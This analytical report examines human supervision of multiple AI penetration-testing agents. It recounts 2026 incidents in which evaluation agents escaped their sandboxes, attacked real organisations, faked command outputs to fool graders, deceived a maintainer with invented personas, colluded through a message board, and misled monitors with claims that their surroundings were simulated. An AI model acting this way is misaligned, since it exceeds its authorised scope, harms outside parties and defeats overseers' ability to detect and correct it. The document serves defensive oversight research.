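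At the middle rate, one person could just about read everything from a single intrusion, but at the highest rate that would take more than four people doing nothing else. The spies evidently didn't try to read it all. The operator stepped in at decision points, for example to tell the agents which passwords to extract, and left the rest to them. It's unclear how many people worked behind the controller or how many mistakes they missed. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had carried out further activity inside nine organisations, while comments to the press suggested some evidence of intrusion at about 70 per cent of the targets.

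Speed also leaves defenders little time. The FBI says some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case, investigated by Google, in which attackers used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. During a ten-minute call to find out whether an attack is part of a test, agents working at CrowdStrike's rate can run another 250 commands. Pausing the test during the call would help, since any attack that continued would have to come from somebody else.

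Defenders who respond can also make an agent more likely to leave its authorised scope. When they block one route, ARTEX's agents look for another, which is what a spy wants. In an authorised test, however, the remaining routes may include some that the client has no right to approve. The risk may therefore be greatest just after a defender has stopped an agent. This is an inference from how the agents work, because the spies had no scope to exceed.

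These accounts come largely from companies that sell protection, and they cover intrusions that somebody noticed, which were probably noisier than average. TrustedSec notes that operators can go slower to attract less attention. But the high speeds don't depend on the best models. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, says the ARTEX campaigns relied on mid-tier models that anyone can download.

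### Ten agents, one mistake

Agents that share a model and a briefing may make the same mistake. If a team starts ten agents on a test and each has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the scope, the expected number of misreadings is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per test, whether or not the agents' errors are related.

If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten agents misread the scope is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If the errors come entirely from a shared source, such as an ambiguous sentence in the briefing, all ten agents misread the scope in 5 per cent of tests and none do in the rest. The middle column below assumes that half of each agent's risk is shared.

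| | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent misreads the scope | 59.9% | 75.2% | 95% |
| One agent does | 31.5% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Two to nine do | 8.6% | 2.5% | 0% |
| All ten do | almost never | 2.5% | 5% |
| Expected misreadings per 100 tests | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Misreadings left over per 100 tests | 1.3 | 20 | 40 |

The last row assumes that the supervisor can stop two agents before the others do harm. That is nearly always enough when errors are independent. If errors are fully shared, the supervisor has no misreadings to handle in 95 tests and ten at once in each of the other five, so 40 of the 50 get past. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but about 30 times as many get past the supervisor when they are fully shared.

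Long quiet periods make this worse because people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. If agents err independently, their supervisor will see a misreading in about two tests out of five, which is a regular reminder to check. Misreadings will occur in only one test in 20 if the agents all make the same errors at the same time.

Agreement among the agents is also less reassuring when they share the same misreading. Suppose three agents vote on whether a server is in scope, and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote will be wrong 5 per cent of the time, as often as one agent alone. TrustedSec says that more attempts can make an investigation more accurate when the model uses the results to reject a wrong idea, but not when it repeats the same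 mistaken assumption.

One advantage of a shared error is that the supervisor has ten chances to notice it. A supervisor who spotted each misreading 45 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would almost certainly spot at least one of the ten and could then stop all the agents. But this only works if the supervisor knows the correct scope. If the briefing is false, as it was for some of the runs that left their scope in 2026, and the supervisor relies on it too, all ten agents will appear to be working within scope.

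Real agents probably fall between the extremes, though there seems to be no published measurement of how closely security agents' errors coincide. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. Ten agents with slightly different task descriptions may therefore read the same scope differently. But agents that share findings can spread an error even if they began independently. In a system like ARTEX, one worker's false entry in the shared graph can become the starting point for the others, so an opponent may need to deceive only one of them.

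### The testing system as a target

An opponent can also attack the framework that directs the agents. In a lawful test, its console may store the client's passwords and a map of the client's weaknesses, and may control agents that are already attacking the network. An intruder who took over the console could continue the attack for their own purposes, and the client's defenders might let the traffic through because they mistook it for the test.

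Many operators have left their consoles reachable from the public internet. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. Check Point's researchers also watched attackers at work from inside the attackers' own consoles. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of PentAGI, a similar framework. ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October, but The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 exposed consoles, nine-tenths of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers counted these consoles by internet address, so one that changed its address could be counted twice, and a reachable console may still be locked.

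Some operators lost control of their records. Vehent recounts that CrowdStrike recovered configuration files and session histories from the infrastructure of a group that attacked South Korean financial companies. The controller in the spying campaign intermittently exposed its agents' transcripts. These leaks helped the victims, but a similar leak from a security company would show attackers how to break into its client.

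The danger can also come with the software or from the target. At least one circulating copy of ARTEX carried a backdoor, a hidden way in for somebody else, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). *Say Shibboleth* describes Mantis, a research decoy that can lead an attacking agent to compromise the agent's own machine. After that, the supervisor can't rely on the dashboard, because whoever controls the machine may also control what the dashboard shows.

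### What an opponent can't easily fake

Programs can check whether many exploits worked, which partly makes up for these difficulties. A string planted on the real server also shows whether an agent reached it or only a decoy. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do well in software engineering because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person's assessment. A supervisor with ten agents summarising contracts would have to read the contracts to be as sure of the results.

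Clients can also help the supervisor check whether agents are being deceived, by telling the supervisor, but not the agents, where the decoys are. The supervisor can then recognize when an agent mistakenly reports a decoy as a real server, and count how often this happens.

These checks work when an agent claims to have done something, but they are much less useful when it claims there is nothing to find. If planted text persuades an agent to leave a server alone, no script can test the exploit it never tried. The supervisor may see only that the agent spent an hour on the network and, as TrustedSec warns, an agent's running time doesn't show how much it tested.

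## What happened when cyber-testing agents left their permitted scope?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, disclosed that AI agents in their hacking tests had attacked people or companies outside the tests. Their accounts are the best evidence so far of how long an agent can attack an outsider before its supervisors notice.

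These tests were evaluations of what the models could do, not work for clients. The testers ran the models without the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, to see their full abilities. Nobody varied the number of agents per supervisor, so the incidents can't show whether fewer agents would have meant faster detection.

| Incident | Began | Discovered | Delay | What led to the discovery |
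|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | An alert from general network monitoring |
| Anthropic, first three | April (the earliest) | 24 July | About 3 months for the earliest | A search of old records |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | 6 to 8 months | Gathering records for outside reviewers |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 19–20 July | 8 to 9 days | An alert about unusual use of credentials |

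In none of these cases did somebody watching a run raise the alarm.

### AISI's alert on the fourth day

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the test, in ten of the runs. Most came from one agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

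AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, but had no monitoring designed for watching the runs live. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

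People evidently acted fast once they knew where to look, but the alert depended on the agent using Tor, which a general security tool would recognise. Messages to a maintainer on an ordinary website look like normal traffic, so without Tor the agent might have continued for much longer.

In the meantime, outsiders supervised the agents. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it. A penetration-testing company can't count on outsiders being as vigilant, because maintainers review strangers' code as part of their work, while the owner of a neglected server may not look at it for months.

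### Anthropic's search through old records

After OpenAI disclosed its own breach on 21 July, Anthropic began a review on 23 July of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents involving six runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Each agent was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests.

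In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The agent had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, the agent published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The agent then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database. In the sixth run, the agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

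By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A supervisor therefore can't conclude from a lack of complaints that the agents have stayed in scope.

Anthropic's staff had missed the incidents partly because of how they checked agents' runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on a sample of transcripts, which record what an agent did and wrote during a run.

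### What a sample of the records would have caught

Reading a sample is a poor way to find something this rare. If reviewers read a random share f of the runs, the chance that they include at least one of the six affected runs is

1 − (1 − f)^6.

Anthropic doesn't give the size of its samples. For a sample of 1 per cent, the formula gives a chance of about 6 per cent. The table also shows the chance of including at least one run from each of the three incidents, which is much lower because two of the incidents involved only one run each.

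| Share of runs read | Hours at ten minutes each | Chance of including any affected run | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 235 | 6% | Almost none |
| 10% | 2,350 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 11,750 | 98% | 23% |
| 100% | 23,500 | 100% | 100% |

Reading everything would take one person about 13 working years. Even these figures are too optimistic, because they allow only ten minutes to find the problem in a run. Anthropic says the affected runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The run with the malicious package contained 1,881 actions, which would take more than five hours to read at ten seconds each. A reviewer who stopped after ten minutes would have reached about the 60th action. By then the agent had been on the real internet for some 30 actions and was just deciding to publish the package.

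The reviewer would also have had to recognise an incident when they saw one. At the 45 per cent detection rate from *Looks Fine to Me*, a reviewer checking the 1 per cent sample would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of catching any of the incidents. The real chance may be even lower, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

AISI could have read the records of all 122 runs in about 20 hours, at ten minutes each. A random sample of 12 would have taken two hours and had roughly a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the ten affected runs. AISI gave every agent internet access by design, and affected runs were about 1,900 times as common there as among the runs that Anthropic reviewed. A security team can't estimate its own failure rate from either organization's rate, because so much depends on how the testers set up the runs.

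### The incident that the first search missed

In its July review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for transcripts of runs with internet access, but the agent overlooked a set of them. The review therefore missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of a Claude model attacked a real target. Staff came across the overlooked set in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

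Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four serious incidents and no others. People could not have read that many transcripts, since at ten minutes each it would take about 850 working years.

The reassuring result therefore depends on how well Claude judges transcripts of Claude. But when Anthropic tested some new monitors that read agents' reasoning after a run, they missed one of the known incidents, the one with the malicious package, because the agent had argued persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. A human reviewer who relied on the agent's explanations might have made the same mistake.

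### OpenAI's earlier warnings

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 hacking tasks, and were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got both through an internal service for installing software. They left each other messages on it and made it send requests to the internet for them.

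OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this well before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table draws on OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert still didn't know about the message board |
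| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the software service failed, and signs that agents had gained administrator access | Staff rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the service's credentials | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

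The length of the delay depends on the starting point. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, eleven and a half days before the last alert. They first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July, a little over eight days before that alert. But agents in separate training runs had already used strangers' login tokens on Hugging Face in late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert. This was the same kind of trespass as the July break-in, but OpenAI has found no link between the two.

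OpenAI also responded more slowly than AISI. Between the alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. OpenAI may have been slower partly because it connected its alert to ExploitGym only later, while AISI's alert led straight to one test machine. A supervisor with many agents needs to know which one caused an alarm to stop it without stopping them all.

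Other agents can use what a stopped agent leaves behind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July an agent running a different internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.

### How the victim found out first

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, when the company still didn't know whose agents were responsible. It had detected the intrusion from a combination of signals, using software that sorts security alerts with a language model. The agents had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

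Hugging Face later estimated that the agents had spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure. It recovered about 17,600 of their actions, which would take one person 49 hours to read at ten seconds each. Its analysts used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack logs. The analysts then switched to a downloadable model that they ran on their own machines. A testing company that plans to use AI to review its agents' logs could have the same problem during an emergency.

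OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned the truth when, after its internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

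Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Together, the agents achieved things that METR thinks even very long-lived agents of similar ability could not have achieved alone. The number of agents therefore mattered because of what they could do as a group, which is a separate issue from how many agents one person can watch.

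Errors also spread through the group. When the attack began, 533 agents were already on the message board, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. One agent paused after noting in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and OpenAI found that the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Requiring agents to stop and ask for permission gives no protection if they accept that permission from each other.

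The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, is roughly 750,000 words, or 52 hours of reading. Even at a million tokens each, the transcripts would have taken one person about 38 working years to read.

The researchers therefore left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the researchers on purpose.

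At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained command outputs that the agents had faked. These were small and obvious tests, meant to fool the automated scorer rather than a human reader. OpenAI says that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two refer to different records.

### Why the agents went beyond the test

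Misconfiguration explains part of what happened. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been sealed as intended. But AISI allowed internet access on purpose, and OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the software service.

A more general explanation is that the agents had tasks that were impossible or seemed so. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions made it seem that no solution existed within the test, and one of Anthropic's agents went looking elsewhere after its practice target shut down. This should worry penetration testers, because a well-defended client network may also give an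 agent no way in. Difficulty doesn't explain every case, however, as AISI notes that some agents left the test even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it as intended.

Clearer instructions might have helped. Anthropic's prompts never stated which systems were in scope, and AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people. Anthropic tested the effect of a reminder by replaying the malicious-package run from points close to harmful actions and inserting a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The agent stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. Without a reminder it never stopped. The agent was already misbehaving when these replays began, so they may understate how well a clear scope works from the outset. But testers shouldn't assume that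 an instruction given at the start of a 20-hour run will still restrain the agent at the end.

According to METR, OpenAI's agents had clear instructions to use only one specified vulnerability in each task. They discussed this rule at length and looked for ways around it. Many joined the attack on Hugging Face after recognising that it was out of scope.

Experts disagreed about how much to blame the models. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says of the agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. Later evidence supports Hobbhahn's view, because better instructions were not enough to keep OpenAI's agents within their permitted scope, as they would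 have been if poor instructions were the only problem.

Anthropic's view moved in the same direction. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the agents kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By October it had concluded that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model from the malicious-package run each result from that run separately, and they judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

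Anthropic had also found it encouraging that one agent stopped by itself when it realised its target was a real company. In replays from that point, the agent backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. The original stop may have been luck, and a supervisor who watched it live could easily have trusted the model too much.

Some models are more likely than others to leave their scope. At AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. These runs weren't fully independent, because later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left for them. In Anthropic's simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A security team that changes its model may therefore need to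 supervise more or less closely, even if it runs the same number of agents.

None of the three organisations was checking in real time whether the agents stayed within their permitted scope. This is probably the main reason the agents could keep attacking outsiders for so long, though it can't explain why they started. OpenAI had software that examines agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't applied it to these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may benefit from hindsight, since OpenAI studied this incident closely while improving its monitors.

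An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June the responders traced an alert to the right evaluation but let the run continue. They may have seen little reason for concern, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks. OpenAI has since reversed the default for its most severe alerts and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

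## Which safeguards reduce the load on supervisors?

The most useful safeguards work without a supervisor's attention, so adding agents doesn't weaken them. In the invented example, one supervisor with twelve agents notices 60 per cent of serious failures and misses about one every ten shifts. If technical limits stopped nine in ten failures before they did harm, misses would fall to about one in 100 shifts. The supervisor would have to notice 96 per cent of serious failures to achieve that by attention alone. The failures that got past the limits would be rarer and probably subtler, but even if the supervisor noticed only 30 per cent of them, misses would fall to about one in 60 shifts.

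### Limits that need no attention

A firewall outside the agent's machine can enforce the scope by allowing traffic only to addresses on the client's list, so the supervisor no longer has to check every target against the list by eye. Nobody seems to have measured how many scope errors such rules prevent in client work. The best evidence is indirect. Anthropic believes that properly sealed test environments would have prevented its incidents.

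Any mistake in the list carries over into the rules. Several companies' websites can also share one address, and a firewall that filters only by address can't tell them apart. A bigger gap opens once an agent has broken into a client's server, because it can attack from there, and its traffic to a supplier's network then leaves through the client's connection without passing the testers' firewall. The client would need matching rules on its own side for as long as the test lasts. Testers also have to leave some openings, such as a way to install software, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service of this kind.

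Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do at the addresses it can reach. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at a conference in August wanted every agent to have its own identity, permissions for its task only and an audit trail. Separate identities save time in an emergency because an alert points to one agent instead of twelve. Amazon's logs, for example, record which agent acted for which employee, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. But finding other people's passwords is part of a penetration test. An agent that starts with a guest account and finds an administrator's password gains powers nobody gave it, and only the network rules then limit where it can use them.

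Rate limits give supervisors more time to respond, because an agent that has gone wrong runs fewer commands before somebody stops it, but they don't help when a single command does the harm. CrowdStrike reported a speed of 1,500 commands an hour for the ARTEX spying campaign. If stopping an agent takes an hour, a limit of 120 commands an hour reduces the number it runs in that time from 1,500 to 120, but a job of 3,000 commands then takes 25 hours instead of two. A limit on how many new machines an agent may contact per hour causes less delay, since it doesn't slow work on a machine already under test. Such a limit would have interrupted the Anthropic agent that scanned about 9,000 targets.

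A cap on simultaneous agents limits how many the team has to supervise at once. Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures of multi-agent systems, and a cap is the simplest protection against it. The cap has to count sub-agents, because a tester with three lead agents that each start eight more will have 27 at work. It should also cover every run that uses the same internal services, because OpenAI's agents worked together through one.

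An agent that runs into a limit may look for a way round it. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer in Amazon's security organisation, describes agents that lack permission to delete a database and then try another way to delete it. He says Amazon gets much better results when it tells the agent why the action is off limits. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) describes a case from June in which an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got round access restrictions on an Australian government portal and read non-public files. The agency responsible didn't hear of it for twelve weeks. Blocked attempts therefore give a supervisor of many agents a warning that takes little effort to collect. A single blocked attempt may be a slip, but software could pause an agent that hits the same limit five times in a row.

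Many organisations don't know how well their stop control works. In a 2026 poll described in ISACA's *RSA 2026* (2026), 56 per cent of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32 per cent believed they could do it within an hour, but they may not have tested this. Goli recommends a tested procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels its queued actions. In penetration testing, the procedure must also deal with anything the agent has left behind, such as a scheduled task on the client's server, which will keep running after the agent has stopped.

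Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that emergency stops depend on someone specifying the triggering events beforehand, and that undoing an agent's work requires a safe state to return to. A supervisor with a stop button can react to something nobody foresaw, but has to notice it first. The team could at least use an unannounced drill to measure how long the response takes once someone has noticed a problem.

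### Software that sorts activity for people

Monitoring software can check the agents' activity for actions that nobody could forbid in advance, and pass on to supervisors only what looks wrong. Suppose twelve agents take 500 actions each per shift, and one action in 25,000 is a serious failure. Without the software, a supervisor would need nearly 17 hours to read all 6,000 actions at ten seconds each. A supervisor who did nothing but read for eight hours, and recognised 60 per cent of the failures they saw, would catch 29 per cent of all failures.

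Now suppose a monitor flags 90 per cent of serious failures and 1 per cent of harmless actions. The supervisor gets about 60 flags a shift and, at two minutes each, reviews them in two hours. If they still recognise 60 per cent of the serious failures they see, they catch 54 per cent of all serious failures, nearly twice as many in a quarter of the time.

In this example, the monitor misses 10 per cent of failures, and the supervisor dismisses another 36 per cent because only about one flag in 280 is real. A monitor that flagged 99 per cent of failures would raise the share caught only from 54 to 59 per cent. Evidence that helped the supervisor recognise 90 per cent of flagged failures would raise it to 81 per cent. A team choosing a monitor should therefore consider the evidence it shows with each flag as well as its catch rate.

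Supervisors may place too much trust in a monitor as well as in the agents. When it flags nothing, a busy supervisor will tend to assume all is well, as participants in the 1992 gauge experiment apparently did. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* mentions using agents to review other agents as one response to overloaded reviewers. This saves more reading, but a reviewing agent built on the same model may share the mistakes of the agents it reviews, and their persuasive reasoning can mislead it, as happened with Anthropic's monitors. Mixing a few random unflagged actions in with the flagged ones would give the supervisor a reason to keep looking at ordinary work.

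### Keeping people able to catch the rest

People get worse at spotting failures they rarely see. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors in agents' output and giving supervisors who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Some airports test screeners the same way, with X-ray software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

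Airports also send undercover testers through checkpoints with real objects. In 2015 ABC News reported that US government testers had got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a detection rate of 4 per cent. The testers knew how the checks worked, so the figure is a poor guide to the detection rate for ordinary luggage. Still, such tests reveal failures that a count of the weapons found would omit.

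Planted errors may also improve detection. Jeremy Wolfe's research group found in 2007 that people searching for rare targets were more willing to report them after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback. In the invented example, a supervisor of twelve agents faces a real failure about once in four shifts. Adding two planted errors per shift would make failures, real and planted together, about nine times as common. The method stops working if the planted errors look different from real ones, because supervisors then learn to spot the tests.

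Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. Mackworth's wartime experiments support breaks. But changing supervisors takes longer with every additional agent. If a new supervisor needs two minutes to catch up on each one, taking over three agents takes six minutes and taking over twelve takes 24. A change every two hours would take up 5 per cent of the time with three agents and 20 per cent with twelve. Pausing the agents while their supervisor rests avoids the handover, and a test, unlike a real attack, can usually wait ten minutes.

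In random deep audits, a colleague reads a few complete runs. These audits add work, and they are unlikely to catch a very rare failure, as the arithmetic of Anthropic's records showed. They are better at revealing common habits, such as approving requests within two seconds or accepting summaries that the raw log contradicts. The auditor should have no stake in the result. Auditors can also check the technical limits, for instance by trying, from an agent's machine, to reach a forbidden address that the team owns. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* argues that people should audit guardrails in this way instead of auditing individual transactions.

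Regular testing by hand preserves the skill that supervisors need to judge an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this practice but don't establish how much is enough. One day a fortnight would take a tenth of a tester's time. Testers could use that day to examine servers that the agents had dismissed as uninteresting. This would also check some of the agents' work, since no script can verify an agent's claim that there is nothing to find.

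### How a team could measure d(n)

A team could plant errors to measure how its detection rate changes with the number of agents. Six testers could each supervise three, six and twelve agents on a sealed copy of a network, where errors can't hurt anyone. Each tester would work through the three levels in a different one of the six possible orders, so that practice doesn't favour any level.

In each half-day session, a colleague would plant two errors at random times in randomly chosen agents. The number would stay the same at every level, because more frequent errors might keep testers alert. The errors should copy ones that agents really make, such as an address with one wrong digit, a failed login reported as a success, or a password used on the wrong machine. The colleague would record whether and how quickly the tester noticed each error, and how often the tester stopped an agent that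 had done nothing wrong.

The work required depends on how small a drop the team wants to detect. The table is based on an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two levels and a 5 per cent chance of finding one where none exists.

| Detection rates to tell apart | Planted errors per level | Half-day sessions per tester | Working days, all six testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 36 | 9 | 27 |
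| 90% and 75% | 108 | 27 | 81 |
| 90% and 80% | 204 | 51 | 153 |

A small company could run a study large enough to show whether detection falls sharply between three agents and twelve. Finding out whether it drops by a few percentage points with each extra agent would take every tester more than five weeks, which is probably too long for one small company, so several would have to pool their results. Even the estimate of a sharp fall would have a wide margin of error. If testers noticed 60 per cent of 36 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 76 per cent. The calculation also treats the errors as independent, but extra agents will affect some testers more than others, so a cautious team would plan more sessions.

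The measured rates would probably make the team look better than it is. Two errors in half a day is far more than real agents should produce, and testers on a practice network know that no outsider is at risk. A few sessions with fewer errors would show how much the frequency matters. The comparison between levels should be more dependable than the rates. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer can reuse such data to judge individuals, so testers may also behave differently if they fear for their jobs. Reporting results only for the whole team would reduce that fear.

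### Should people approve actions at all?

Some practitioners think that human approval of agents' actions cannot work. Brandwine compares it to alarms in an emergency room, where a nurse responds to every alarm on the first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones. People who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, he says, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Amazon relies instead on fixed bans on destructive actions, a cap on each agent's privileges and narrower permissions generated for each task. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, as calling a human in the loop "just too slow" when agents are attacking.

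Mitchell and colleagues accept that approval works badly today but draw the opposite conclusion. They want developers to redesign agents around what supervisors need. For example, a supervisor might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review a complete unit of work instead of a stream of single commands. Without such changes, they argue, supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on approvals from tired people, the training may reward confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

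The claim that supervising agents makes people worse at it goes further than the evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and it draws partly on people's accounts of their own boredom and on a brain study of essay writing. The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results to evaluate while an agent takes actions. That difference makes supervision harder, but it doesn't prove that people get worse at it. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than less experienced users do, which is weak evidence that they don't get worse.

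The practitioners have the better evidence on routine commands, since Anthropic's automatic check stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. DeSouza's argument about speed applies to incident responders, who have to act faster than an attacker, but it is much weaker for penetration testing, where the client loses little if an agent waits. Automatic limits enforce only what somebody thought to write down, and they can't establish whether the client owns a server.

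In practice, the two camps propose many of the same safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues include preset limits and automatic checks among their remedies, and Amazon still uses human review. Its cloud business, AWS, recommends that a person approve even low-risk changes by agents. After a series of incidents, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

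They differ more over what the responsible person must be able to do. Under Amazon's policy, whoever deploys an agent is responsible for any outage it causes, even if they didn't approve the step that caused it. That gives people a reason to set careful limits. But if one tester deploys twenty agents and can't follow any of them, the policy assigns blame without making harm less likely.

### What the rules require

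Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and bring it to a safe halt. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a modest remedy, since training about errors from this bias only partly helped participants in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation.

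These duties don't apply yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

A tool built only for penetration testing will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. The high-risk uses listed in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* include biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not security testing. The closest category is critical infrastructure, where the Act covers safety components, but its recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity.

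The status of general-purpose agents is less certain. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A tester might therefore use a system that is high-risk for reasons unrelated to hacking. The testing company's duties would still be light. It would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty to implement the provider's oversight measures.

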